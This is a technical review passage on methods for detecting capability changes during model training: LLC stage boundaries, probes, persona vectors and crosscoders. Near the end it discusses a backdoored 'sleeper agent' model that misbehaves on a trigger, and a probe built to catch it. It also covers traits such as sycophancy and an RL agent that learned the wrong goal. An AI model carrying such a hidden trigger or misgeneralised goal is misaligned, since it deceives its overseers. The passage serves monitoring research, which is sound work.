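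The LLC rose as the regression model learned to use its examples, as the free energy formula suggests. But the LLC fell during LM3, LR3 and LR4. A plausible explanation for the falls in the regression model is that when a normalisation weight reaches zero, later weights that multiply its output no longer affect the prediction, so the loss becomes more degenerate. Hoogland and colleagues stress that this argument requires the weights to become exactly zero and may not account for the whole fall. They don't know why the LLC fell in LM3, just as the induction circuit was starting to form.

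These falls show that an alarm triggered only by increases in the LLC could miss changes that a developer would want to know about. In LR3, the LLC fell while the regression model kept improving on typical inputs but became less reliable on extreme ones.

The researchers repeated both experiments with five random seeds. All five regression runs had the same five stages, and all five language runs had stages LM1 to LM4. The results were less consistent late in training, when the rule split LM5 into further stages in three of the five language runs. The researchers draw no conclusions from the extra stages because the estimates were so noisy by then. The method was therefore least informative during LM5, which takes up about two thirds of the run.

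The match between stages and changes is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because the researchers found the boundaries first and then looked for changes in behaviour and structure that fitted them. Models learn many things during training, so with enough measurements some change will fall near almost any boundary. Some changes also crossed the boundaries. For example, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to connect during LM2, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed any sign of induction.

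The results for a one-layer language model are less tidy. Like the two-layer model, it learned to predict from the current token, began to use positions and improved on common sequences at about step 900. But step 900 was its second stage boundary. The first, at about step 400, marked the start of a fall in the LLC that the researchers did not investigate closely. In both models, the LLC fell before a bump in the loss. That would be a useful early warning if it held generally, but the evidence so far comes from two small models.

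### From a curve to a stage boundary

To find the boundaries, Hoogland and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the noisy LLC estimates using a Gaussian process. They calculate the curve's slope against the logarithm of training time, so that a rise of 10 between steps 1,000 and 2,000 counts the same as a rise of 10 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. A boundary is a point where the slope is zero. If the curve levels off without turning, they also count a point where the curve is at its flattest and its slope is below a chosen tolerance.

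The rule requires no further judgement once someone has chosen the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, the time axis and the checkpoint spacing, but different choices can produce different stages.

A boundary marks a pause between changes. The induction heads formed during LM4, which lasted 8,500 steps, or 17 per cent of the run. An alarm at the start of LM4 would have gone off as the heads started to form, and one at the end would have gone off after the model had improved at using context. A monitor might do better to watch for a steep slope, which would indicate the change itself.

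The published rule is retrospective because the smooth curve at each checkpoint depends on later checkpoints. During a run, a monitor can't distinguish a plateau from noise until more estimates arrive, which reduces lead time. Barez and colleagues conclude that the evidence for the LLC as a detector is largely retrospective and that nobody has used it to predict a transition before it happened.

Estimating the coefficient at many checkpoints also takes a lot of computation. In the main language experiment, each estimate used 20 chains of 200 steps with the same batch size as training, so it took about as many gradient calculations as 4,000 training steps. The estimates for all the checkpoints took around 200 hours on an A100 GPU, while training took about six hours. For the repeat runs, the researchers used fewer chains and reduced the estimation time to about 2 hours on Google's TPU chips,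 compared with about 1.5 hours for training.

They also reset the random seed at every checkpoint, so that each set of chains used the same batches and noise. Some of the sampling error therefore cancels in comparisons between consecutive checkpoints. This smoothed the curve without changing its overall shape, and a live monitor could do the same without extra computation.

### The comparison with the Hessian

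For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues also measured curvature, using the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues. These revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. Curvature and the LLC rose together in the first part of LR2, but from about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the LLC continued to rise. Both fell in the first part of LR3. The curvature began to rise again at about step 120,000.

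The researchers say the results differ because the steepest directions dominate the Hessian measures, whereas the LLC also reflects nearly flat ones. This explanation fits the theory, but the comparison covers one small model and one batch of 1,024 examples, and the researchers used the LLC to define the boundaries that the Hessian measures missed. A fairer comparison would use changes identified by other means.

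The loss curve is a stronger baseline here. It clearly showed the first two boundaries in the regression model, so the LLC added only the last two. One separates two stages during which the same collapse was under way, and the other begins a stage with no known change.

Hoogland and colleagues also argue that the LLC is more practical for large models, because its computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, while the full Hessian grows with the square of that number. This comparison overstates the LLC's advantage, since the usual methods for estimating sharpness and the Hessian trace never build the full matrix.

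### Larger language models and compression

Urdshals and colleagues estimated the LLC of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. The LLC rose smoothly during training in all models with at least 160 million weights, so the boundary rule would detect few boundaries in them.

The LLC may still detect transitions in larger models despite this result. The study used checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000 and left out later ones because the original runs appeared to become unstable. Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that induction heads form in these models at about step 390, given Pythia's batches of 1,024 texts with 2,048 tokens each. If that is right, the best-known transition was over before the study's first checkpoint. Pythia's early public checkpoints could be used to test whether the LLC detects it at this scale.

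The main purpose of the study was to find out whether the estimates mean anything for models this large, whose true LLCs nobody knows. The researchers compared the estimates with how far they could compress each checkpoint. If the low-loss region around the weights is large, rounding the weights should do little harm. Their theory puts the number of bits needed per weight at about

(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

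where d is the number of weights and ε is the permitted rise in loss. For an ε of 1/1,024, a model with an LLC of d/2 would need about 5 bits per weight, and a model with an LLC of d/4 would need 2.5.

Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights to fewer and fewer allowed values until the loss rose by 0.5. Checkpoints with higher LLC estimates were harder to compress this way. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, a straight line fitted the relationship with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

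This is good evidence that the estimates are more than sampling noise, but the correlation is less informative than it sounds. Both the LLC and the difficulty of compression increased during training, so each would correlate with almost anything that increased steadily. Plotting the compression limit against the training step instead of against the LLC gives curves of similar shape. The result also varied with the type of compression. When the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the limit for the largest model levelled off late in training while the LLC kept rising.

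The computation is more manageable here than in the small language model. One estimate for the 6.9-billion-weight model used four chains of 100 steps and took about 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU. The chains processed about 26 million tokens, roughly as many as Pythia processes in 12 training steps. The step size had to shrink as the models grew, from 0.001 for the smallest to 0.000003 for the largest, so settings from a small trial model can't be used unchanged in a large run.

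An abrupt jump in the LLC may also be unrelated to a new ability. The 14-million-weight model had a very large estimate at step 90,000, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. It makes sense to look for loss spikes and check the chain traces before investigating what a model has learned.

### Changes of strategy in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model acts in an environment and training makes actions that lead to reward more likely. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, proved a version of the free energy formula for this setting. It replaces loss with regret, the gap between the reward a policy (a rule for choosing actions) earns and the best possible reward. The theorem again describes a generalised form of Bayesian inference, and it also requires a condition on the rewards,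 which holds, for example, if actions have predictable results and the model can represent an optimal policy.

From the formula, the researchers predicted that ordinary training would move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, and that the LLC would rise at each step. They tested this with a mouse that searches for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner and otherwise in a random cell. Many runs went through three phases, and the table gives the average LLC estimate in each for 25 models:

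| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret dropped quickly between phases as the LLC rose. The theory had predicted the direction of the change, so this is better evidence than a match found afterwards. However, the researchers chose the training settings for these 25 models to make all three phases as common as possible. With some other settings, the mouse went straight from phase 1 to phase 3.

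The second phase shows why such changes matter for safety. A mouse that always heads for the corner looks competent whenever the cheese is there, but it has learned the wrong goal. In this experiment, the LLC jumped when the mouse switched to the right goal, but regret fell at the same time, so the LLC gave no earlier warning than ordinary measurements of performance. It might be more useful where the tests don't include cases that distinguish the two goals. But the estimator measures regret on a chosen set of situations, so it could also miss the difference if the cheese were in the corner in all of them.

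Late in phase 3, the LLC gradually declined although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to training settling on a simpler representation of the same policy. Given the effect of the tether, a fall in curvature could also have contributed.

Sampling was harder than in language modelling. A chain that strays too far from the checkpoint reaches a generic bad policy, where measurements are uninformative because regret has an upper limit. If the chain is held too close to the checkpoint, the excess regret is so small that noise dominates it. The researchers used five chains of 6,000 steps with 4,800 grid layouts per step, or 144 million layouts for each estimate.

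### Locating the change with refined LLCs

Researchers can't tell from a jump in a whole network's LLC which part changed or what it learned. Hoogland and colleagues could interpret their stages because they already had tests for token sequences, attention patterns and induction. They expect only large changes, such as learning to use context, to produce separate stages. A narrow but dangerous skill might affect too few weights to stand out.

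A refined LLC narrows the search to one part of the network at a time. The sampler changes only the weights in that part, such as a single attention head. Elliott and colleagues describe a study of transformers by George Wang and others that used this method to detect attention heads taking on different roles during training. The separate curves for each head contained information that is lost in a single number for the whole model.

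Researchers can also estimate a refined LLC on a chosen type of data. If one head's estimate rose on code but stayed level on ordinary prose, an investigator would know to examine that head on code. A related measure, the susceptibility, tracks how a component's estimate responds to a small change in the data mixture.

Each component needs its own chains, so measuring all 16 attention heads in Hoogland and colleagues' language model would take 16 sets of chains per checkpoint, or 32 for two types of data. To reduce the computation, developers could regularly estimate the LLC of the whole network and measure single heads only around a suspicious change, if they had kept those checkpoints. They would still miss a change in one head that left the overall estimate almost unchanged.

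## Training probes on successive checkpoints

To use a probe, a researcher chooses a property and measures how well a small classifier can predict it from the network's activations. If the classifier's performance changes between checkpoints, the researcher already knows which property the change concerns. A jump in the LLC, by contrast, can show that part of a network has changed without showing what it learned.

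### Fitting a probe

Suppose the property is whether a noun is singular or plural. The researcher labels several thousand nouns in sentences, runs the sentences through a checkpoint and records the activations h at one layer, at the position of each noun. A linear probe computes

score = w · h + b

and answers "plural" if the score is positive. The researcher fits w and b on part of the labelled data and measures accuracy on the rest. Repeating this at every checkpoint gives a curve, and comparing layers shows where in the network the property becomes readable.

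Ten thousand 30-token sentences contain 300,000 tokens, less than 1 per cent of what K2-Horizon's largest model processed in one training step. Probing also needs only forward passes through the model. Labelling the sentences takes more work, but the same labels can be used for every checkpoint in the run.

Barez and colleagues describe an early study in which Leo Liu and others used the method on RoBERTa, a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words. The model acquired linguistic knowledge early and quickly, but factual and commonsense knowledge slowly. Its reasoning stayed weak throughout pretraining.

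### Refitting the probe or keeping it fixed

A researcher can train a new probe at every checkpoint, or train one probe and reuse it on later checkpoints. Reusing a probe works only if the network keeps representing the probed property in the same directions. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe trained at one checkpoint performs worse at another, because the directions that represent a property keep drifting after their meaning has settled.

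Imagine activations with only two coordinates. Plural nouns average (2, 0), singular nouns average (−2, 0), and individual nouns scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate. The best probe reads the first coordinate. Now let further training rotate the representation without changing how far apart the two groups are:

| Rotation | Average for plural nouns | Fixed probe | Refitted probe |
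|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (2, 0) | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 60° | (1, 1.73) | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 90° | (0, 2) | 50.0% | 97.7% |

A later layer could still use the difference between singular and plural as well as before if its weights rotated along with the representation, even though the fixed probe's curve looks as if the network has lost that difference.

Refitting the probe at each checkpoint avoids this problem, but a new probe will find the information wherever it is, including in a direction that no later layer uses. The probe's accuracy can therefore rise without any change in what the model does, and stay high after the model has stopped using the property.

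Detecting a new ability usually requires refitting the probe at each checkpoint. A probe fitted before the property exists has no signal to fit, and one from an earlier training run will generally fail because a different random initialisation puts the same property in a different direction. A refitted probe needs only the current checkpoint and the labels, so it works during a live run. A fixed probe is more useful for tracking a property that the model already represents. If its accuracy falls while a refitted probe's accuracy stays steady, the representation has moved.

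### Control tasks and causal checks

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. In a control task, the researcher gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so the probe can succeed only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. If a linear probe scores 90 per cent on the real labels and 55 per cent on the random ones, its selectivity is 35 points. A larger probe might score 93 and 83 per cent, but its result would be weaker evidence because its selectivity is only 10 points. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes for this reason.

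An untrained network provides another baseline. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers*, fitted their probes to randomly initialised models and got results at or near chance, which suggests that training created the structure they found later. A monitor needs no extra work to get this baseline if the developers save a checkpoint at step 0.

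Neither baseline shows that the model uses the property. Amnesic probing tests this by removing the probe's direction w from the activations:

new h = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) × w

Removing the part of h = (3, 1) that lies along w = (1, 1) leaves (1, −1), and the probe can no longer be used to detect the property. A drop in the model's performance is evidence that it relied on the removed information. If performance doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. In activation patching, the researcher instead copies the part of the activation that lies along w from an input with the property into an input without it, then checks whether the output changes to match. Both tests need a behaviour to measure and a choice of layer, so it makes sense to run them after an alarm rather than at every checkpoint.

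### Syntactic attention before grammar

The best evidence that internal structure can appear before an ability comes from research on grammar. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT-base, a masked language model with about 110 million parameters, and looked for attention heads that connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. They call this pattern syntactic attention structure.

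Their probe reads attention instead of fitting a classifier. For each word, it takes the other word with the strongest attention link in a given head as that head's prediction of the word's grammatical parent. It then selects the most accurate head for each type of relation, and the final score is the share of words whose parents these heads identify correctly. Only the choice of heads is fitted, so the probe has little room to learn grammar itself. To measure behaviour, the researchers used BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A model passes a pair if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence, for example "These patients do respect themselves" over the same sentence ending in "himself".

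The loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000 in every run. The attention score jumped at the start of this drop and then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began to jump during the second part of the drop. The attention score therefore led BLiMP accuracy by at most about 10,000 steps, or 1 per cent of the planned million-step run. The researchers dated both jumps with the greatest-acceleration formula that Kangaslahti and colleagues later used, so this result is retrospective. Both jumps remained when the researchers replaced the accuracies with continuous scores, and when they measured training time by the weight norm or by the distance the weights had travelled.

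Chen and colleagues then tested whether grammar depends on the attention structure. They added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Training | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Structure rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Structure penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
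| Structure penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Penalising the structure throughout training lowered BLiMP accuracy and removed its sudden rise. Rewarding the structure raised the loss even more but left BLiMP accuracy unchanged, so a generally worse model does not fully explain the drop in accuracy. When the researchers changed the time at which the structure formed, BLiMP accuracy still jumped after it. These results are much stronger support for an early-warning signal than seeing one measure rise before the other.

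The level of the signal is less informative than its timing. Across 25 fully trained BERT models with different random seeds, the attention score did not correlate with BLiMP accuracy or loss. All of these models had acquired the structure long before training ended, and their scores covered a narrow range, so a threshold that separates checkpoints before the change from those after it may not help predict which of two trained models is better at grammar.

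The experiment also revealed a change that the probe could not detect. With the structure penalised, the loss dropped suddenly at about step 6,000 as the model adopted some other strategy, unrelated to the attention pattern being measured. Removing the penalty during that drop, rather than earlier or later, produced the worst models. Developers who respond to an alarm by immediately changing the training settings could therefore harm the model, although this evidence comes from one kind of penalty in one kind of model.

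### Recall circuits during a plateau

*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar order in the learning of facts. The researchers trained a 44-million-parameter transformer on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthplace, employer and four other details. Every biography was newly worded, and they tested the model on sentence patterns not used for that person in training, so it could not succeed by memorizing sentences.

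The loss was measured on the words that state each person's details. A model that has learned the 500 possible employers but not who works where has a loss of ln 500, or about 6.2 nats, on the employer's name. The model's loss quickly fell to this level and stayed there for a long plateau, and then the model began to learn about individuals. Models with 163 and 400 million parameters went through the same three phases.

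During the plateau, the model attended more and more to the person's name when it was about to state a detail. To test whether this affected learning, Zucchet and colleagues restarted training from the same initial weights but replaced the new model's attention patterns with those from a saved checkpoint of the first run. Patterns from later in the plateau made the new model learn faster, and patterns from after it eliminated the plateau entirely. The first model had therefore plateaued largely because it lacked these attention patterns.

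Two details complicate their use as a warning. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained network, because the model at first attended to words such as "works for" and neglected the name. A monitor would therefore have seen the signal worsen before it improved. The lead time also depends on the data. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people in the dataset and shortened when some people appeared more often than others, so developers could not apply a lead time measured on one data mixture to another.

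Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, tracked a linear probe's accuracy through an abrupt improvement in a two-layer transformer. The model added numbers modulo 59, with some of the numbers given as variables, as in "b = 17, b + 19". The probe predicted a variable's name from the activations at the number assigned to it. Its accuracy had reached about 80 per cent by around step 5,000, before the model's accuracy on sums with variables jumped between steps 5,300 and 5,400. The probe's accuracy then rose to 100 per cent.

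The probe did not register a second jump, between steps 14,500 and 16,000, when the model learned to handle variables in positions that the training data had excluded. The probe could already read the variable names by then, and the remaining fault lay in how the model routed them. Exoo and colleagues also knew which information to probe for because they had reverse-engineered the trained network, as Nanda and colleagues had done for modular addition.

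### A jump that comes from the noise

Like exact-match accuracy, probe accuracy can jump even when the underlying change is smooth. Suppose a probe distinguishes two equally common classes, and the distance between their averages quadruples from each checkpoint to the next. The table gives this separation in units of the noise, which is the standard deviation within each class:

| Checkpoint | Separation | Probe accuracy |
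|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 50.2% |
| 2 | 0.03 | 50.6% |
| 3 | 0.125 | 52.5% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 5 | 2 | 84.1% |
| 6 | 8 | 100.0% |

Probe accuracy rises by less than 10 points over the first three intervals and by 40 points over the last two, where the separation exceeds the noise level. With 400 test examples, the standard error of the accuracy is 2.5 points, so accuracy at the first three checkpoints would be hard to distinguish from chance.

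Plotting the separation itself on a logarithmic axis gives a straight line and avoids the false jump. The probe's loss is also continuous, but it would not help here because it bends at nearly the same place as the accuracy. It starts at 0.693 nats and has fallen by only about 0.002 at checkpoint 3. Measuring a small separation requires more data. With 400 examples the standard error is 0.1, while 40,000 examples reduce it to 0.01, which is small enough to detect the separation at checkpoint 2.

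### Adding geometric measures

A probe may become more accurate because the network has reorganised or because one direction in its activations has grown slightly stronger. Aljaafari and colleagues try to distinguish these cases by tracking probes alongside the curvature of the loss and the intrinsic dimension of the activations, which is roughly the number of independent ways the activations vary. To estimate intrinsic dimension, they measure the distances r₁ and r₂ from each activation to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, then divide 1 by the average of ln(r₂/r₁). If the second neighbour is always 10 per cent farther away than the first, the estimate is about 10.

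In small transformers trained on artificial English-like sentences, the curvature collapsed and the intrinsic dimension stabilised at about the time grammatical and semantic accuracy rose. Chen and colleagues used the same estimator on BERT and found that the dimension declined for most of training but rose between the jump in attention structure and the jump in grammatical ability. Intrinsic dimension needs no labels, and these results make it a plausible measure to track alongside a probe, but it gives no early warning when both change at the same time.

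The curvature measure is less convincing. It divides the Hessian trace by the square root of the effective number of curved directions, so it rises when curvature is concentrated in a few directions. Aljaafari and colleagues associate a high score with memorisation or reorganisation, but they interpret concentrated curvature on its own as a sign of abstraction. The score also requires Hessian eigenvalues, which are difficult to compute in a large model.

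### Predicting how skills develop

Representations can also help estimate the learning curve of an untested skill. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) evaluated models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 small tasks, using about 20 checkpoints from the first trillion tokens of each run. Some tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and others chained simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING".

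Skills appeared in a similar order across models. Dating each skill to the first checkpoint with at least 80 per cent accuracy gave an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. The agreement dropped substantially when the threshold was a fraction of each model's own best score instead. Chained tasks usually emerged no earlier than their component tasks, but 22 of 76 comparisons were exceptions.

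To predict a chained task's curve, Liu and colleagues represent each task by a function vector, an average of activations over prompts that the model answers correctly. They estimate the task's accuracy at each step from the accuracies of the other tasks at that step, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors. The predictions' average R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models. For one 7-billion-parameter model, R² was 0.99 for translating French into English capitals but only 0.51 for translating English into French capitals.

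R² here is a squared correlation, so a predicted curve with the right shape can score well even if its values are too high or too low. Predictions from simple tasks alone had an R² of 0.86 for the 13-billion-parameter model, but an average error of 24 percentage points.

This method can reduce the number of evaluations, but it does not forecast later scores, because a prediction for step 50,000 uses other tasks' scores from the same step. The function vector also has to come from a model that already gets some answers right, so an ability that has not yet appeared has no vector. The stable order in which skills appear may be more useful for monitoring. A skill that appears much earlier than it did in comparable runs is a reason to investigate, and Liu and colleagues suggest using their tasks this way.

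### Following traits during fine-tuning

Fixed probes are better suited to fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset, than to pretraining, because the model already has representations to follow. Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, which are directions in activation space for character traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), malice or a tendency to make things up. An automated procedure finds each direction from a written description of the trait. In its simplest form, such a direction is the average activation when a model shows the trait minus the average when it does not.

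The signal at a later checkpoint is how far the average activation on a fixed set of prompts has moved along the vector v since fine-tuning began:

shift = (average h now − average h at the start) · v / ‖v‖

In the work that Barez and colleagues review, this movement correlated strongly with changes in the trait, including unintended ones. Researchers could also project training examples onto the vector before fine-tuning to flag those likely to induce the trait. Adding the vector to the activations during fine-tuning limited how much of the trait the model acquired, which suggests that the direction causally influences the behaviour.

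An alarm based on a persona vector is easy to understand and also covers gradual changes in disposition. A strong correlation between the vector and the behaviour does not show that the alarm would give early warning, because the two may change at the same time. A direction found on one set of prompts or in one model may also fail on another, so developers would have to check periodically that the vector still controls the trait. Early in pretraining, the model may have no stable character for the vector to describe.

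### What the labels leave out

Probes take little computation and identify which property changed, so they are among the most practical signals for changes that developers already worry about. The changes they can detect depend on the labels used to train them. Zucchet and colleagues found that their model began giving overconfident false answers about unfamiliar people at the same time as it learned facts about familiar ones, and a probe for factual knowledge would have detected only the improvement.

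A probe can sometimes detect dangerous behaviour without being trained on examples of it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave when its prompt contained a trigger. The probe's direction was the difference between the model's activations after answering "yes" and "no" to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe ranked a triggered input above a normal one more than 99 per cent of the time, even though the data used to fit it contained neither the trigger nor the misbehaviour.

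That result is a reason to run generic probes for danger at every checkpoint, but it came from a finished model with an artificial fault, and the test inputs included the trigger. During a real training run, nobody would know which inputs to try. A low score is weak evidence of safety, since the property may be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Finding changes that nobody has specified in advance requires features learned without labels.

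## Comparing checkpoints with crosscoders

Crosscoders learn features without labels. They decompose the activations of several checkpoints into one shared set of features, so a researcher can look for features that one checkpoint has and another lacks. The researcher then works out what a feature means by reading the texts that activate it most.

### From sparse dictionaries to crosscoders

Networks appear to represent many more concepts than a layer has coordinates. This is possible if each concept has its own direction in activation space and only a few concepts are active on any one token. A sparse dictionary is a list of such directions, learned from the activations. The usual tool for learning one, a sparse autoencoder, has two parts:

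f = ReLU(E a + b)

rebuilt a = D f + d

The encoder E turns an activation vector a into a long list f of feature activations, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder D reconstructs the vector from this list, and each column of D is one feature's direction. The offsets b and d are constants. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, so a few features account for most of each activation.

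Separate dictionaries for each checkpoint would be hard to compare, because feature 500 in one has no connection to feature 500 in the next. Matching features by similarity is also unreliable, because dictionaries trained from different random seeds learn partly different features (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Read Out*).

Crosscoders, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2024, avoid the matching problem by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints at once. For checkpoints numbered c,

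f = σ(sum over c of E_c a_c + b)

rebuilt a_c = D_c f + d_c

Each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder, but each token has only one list of feature activations, f, which all the decoders share. The function σ sets weak activations to zero. In the original version, training minimises the total reconstruction error plus this penalty, added up over all checkpoints c and features i:

λ × f_i × ‖D_c,i‖

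Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the decoder norm ‖D_c,i‖ is the length of feature i's direction at checkpoint c. If a feature is absent from a checkpoint, a nonzero norm there makes the reconstruction worse and adds to the penalty, so training pushes the norm towards zero.

Suppose a feature has decoder norms of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.9 at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, and an activation of 10 on a certain token:

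| Step | Decoder norm | Size of the feature's contribution | Share of the total norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.9 | 9 | 93% |

The feature formed almost entirely between steps 2,000 and 3,000. The earlier rise in its norm from 0.02 to 0.05 means little, because absent features often keep a small norm. At norms this small, a feature's direction is also mostly noise.

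### Features that form near step 1,000

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) fitted crosscoders to middle-layer activations from 32 of the 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. The 32 included all 20 checkpoints before step 10,000 and 12 from the rest of the run. The largest dictionary had 98,304 features for Pythia-160M and 32,768 for Pythia-6.9B.

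Some features were present in the randomly initialised network. Their norms dipped and recovered around step 128, then gradually declined. Most of the others began to form near step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. Some of these grew abruptly and others gradually, so a sudden transition in a model's behaviour need not correspond to a sudden change in every feature behind it. Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints.

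Feature directions before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to those after it, and from then on they turned much more slowly. Ge and colleagues call this a drastic shift in direction. However, their measurement covers features that had barely formed before step 1,000, so their early directions may have been mostly noise. The measurement therefore doesn't show that working features rotated by 90 degrees.

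The timing is approximate because Pythia's neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000. But the same pattern appeared in two more Pythia-160M runs with different seeds and in a GPT-2 model. It also appeared with a different set of texts and with only 16 checkpoints, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of one dictionary.

Loss fell steeply before most features had formed, while the models were mainly learning how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. The first stages in Hoogland and colleagues' small language model were similar. An alarm that counts new features would go off near step 1,000 in each of these runs, less than 1 per cent of the way through Pythia's training. It would need a separate baseline for the rest of the run.

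To check that the decoder norm reflects a feature's presence, the researchers trained a linear probe at each checkpoint to predict when the feature was active. The probes' errors fell as the norms rose, with an average correlation of −0.87. This supports using the norm as a measure of presence, although the labels for the probes came from the crosscoder itself.

They also tested whether the features affect behaviour. In "The teachers near the desk are", the model must choose a verb that agrees with "teachers", not "desk". Features for plural nouns formed first, followed by features that mark the end of the phrase between subject and verb. Removing a few tens of features disrupted agreement, and keeping only those features largely preserved it. Three different features were the largest contributor at different points in training, so the mechanism behind an ability can change after the ability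 has appeared. The method was less successful on a task that requires tracking which of two people receives an object. Removing the top features severely hurt performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it.

### Measuring when a feature matters

A feature can be present without affecting the task a researcher cares about. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measure its effect instead of its norm. They set a feature's activation to zero at a checkpoint and calculate how far the log-probability of the correct word falls relative to that of a wrong one. This is the feature's indirect effect (IE). To avoid a separate test for every feature, they estimate it from gradients. Relative Indirect Effects (RelIE) divides the size of the effect at each checkpoint by the total:

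RelIE at checkpoint c = |IE at c| / sum of |IE| over all checkpoints

If a feature's effects at three checkpoints are 0.1, 0.4 and 1.5, its RelIE values are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.75. RelIE uses the absolute value of each effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another gets the same score at both.

The researchers applied this to Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters. They chose the checkpoints by looking for jumps in accuracy on subject-verb agreement and shifts in the similarity of activations. In Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50 per cent to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, so the main crosscoder compared checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. The first two are at roughly steps 500 and 2,000, on either side of the turning point that Ge and colleagues found.

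Early in training, many of the features that mattered for agreement responded to particular tokens, such as the "ans" in "vans". Later ones responded to broader categories, such as plural nouns for people. Features kept changing between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, after accuracy had levelled off. One that became important then responded to nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" and "performance".

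These experiments explain a transition that ordinary tests had already found. They don't show that a crosscoder would have detected it, since the visible shifts determined which checkpoints went into the crosscoder. RelIE also needs a task with known right and wrong answers, so using it loses the crosscoder's main advantage over a probe.

Bayazit and colleagues checked RelIE by removing important features one at a time. The relative damage from each removal at two Pythia checkpoints had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with RelIE and 0.79 with the relative decoder norm. RelIE estimates the effect of the same kind of removal on the same task, which gave it an advantage, so the result is stronger evidence for the gradient estimate than against the norm.

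The crosscoder also left out part of what the models use. Replacing Pythia's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.03 nats at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The crosscoder would not detect a new feature in the part of a late checkpoint's activations that it fails to reconstruct.

### A crosscoder for the output layer

He et al. fitted crosscoders to weights instead of activations. They used the unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and treated each row's values across 32 checkpoints as one example. This method needs no input text and covers the whole vocabulary. The crosscoders' dictionaries explained 81 to 92 per cent of the variation in the rows of three Pythia models and one OLMo model.

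The researchers combined six measures, including changes in decoder norms and rotations of feature directions, to find when the rows changed most. The combined score is high only when several measures change together. They compared it with scores from randomly shifting each measure in time, to see how often peaks would coincide by chance. In Pythia, the rows reorganised between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through training, a window that includes step 1,000. Few studies of training checkpoints use a control like the random shifts, but it requires the whole curve, so a live monitor could not apply it unchanged.

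He and colleagues also show how behavioural tests can make an ability seem to emerge later than it does. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". Passing the same final activations through the unembedding from the end of training makes "are" more probable. The early model had already encoded that the subject was plural, but its own unembedding did not yet convert that information into the correct verb.

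A monitor that reads activations could therefore give some lead time, but how much depends on the training settings. The researchers varied only the learning rate of the unembedding across 31-million-parameter models, training each model once. A higher rate closed the gap between internal information and output sooner, with little effect on the final loss.

### The size of the dictionary

A crosscoder stores an encoder and a decoder for every checkpoint. Pythia-6.9B's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so the dictionary that Ge and colleagues trained on it contains

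2 × 32 × 32,768 × 4,096 ≈ 8.6 billion weights

That is more weights than the model itself has, and it covers only one layer. Dictionaries of this size for all 32 layers would have about 275 billion weights.

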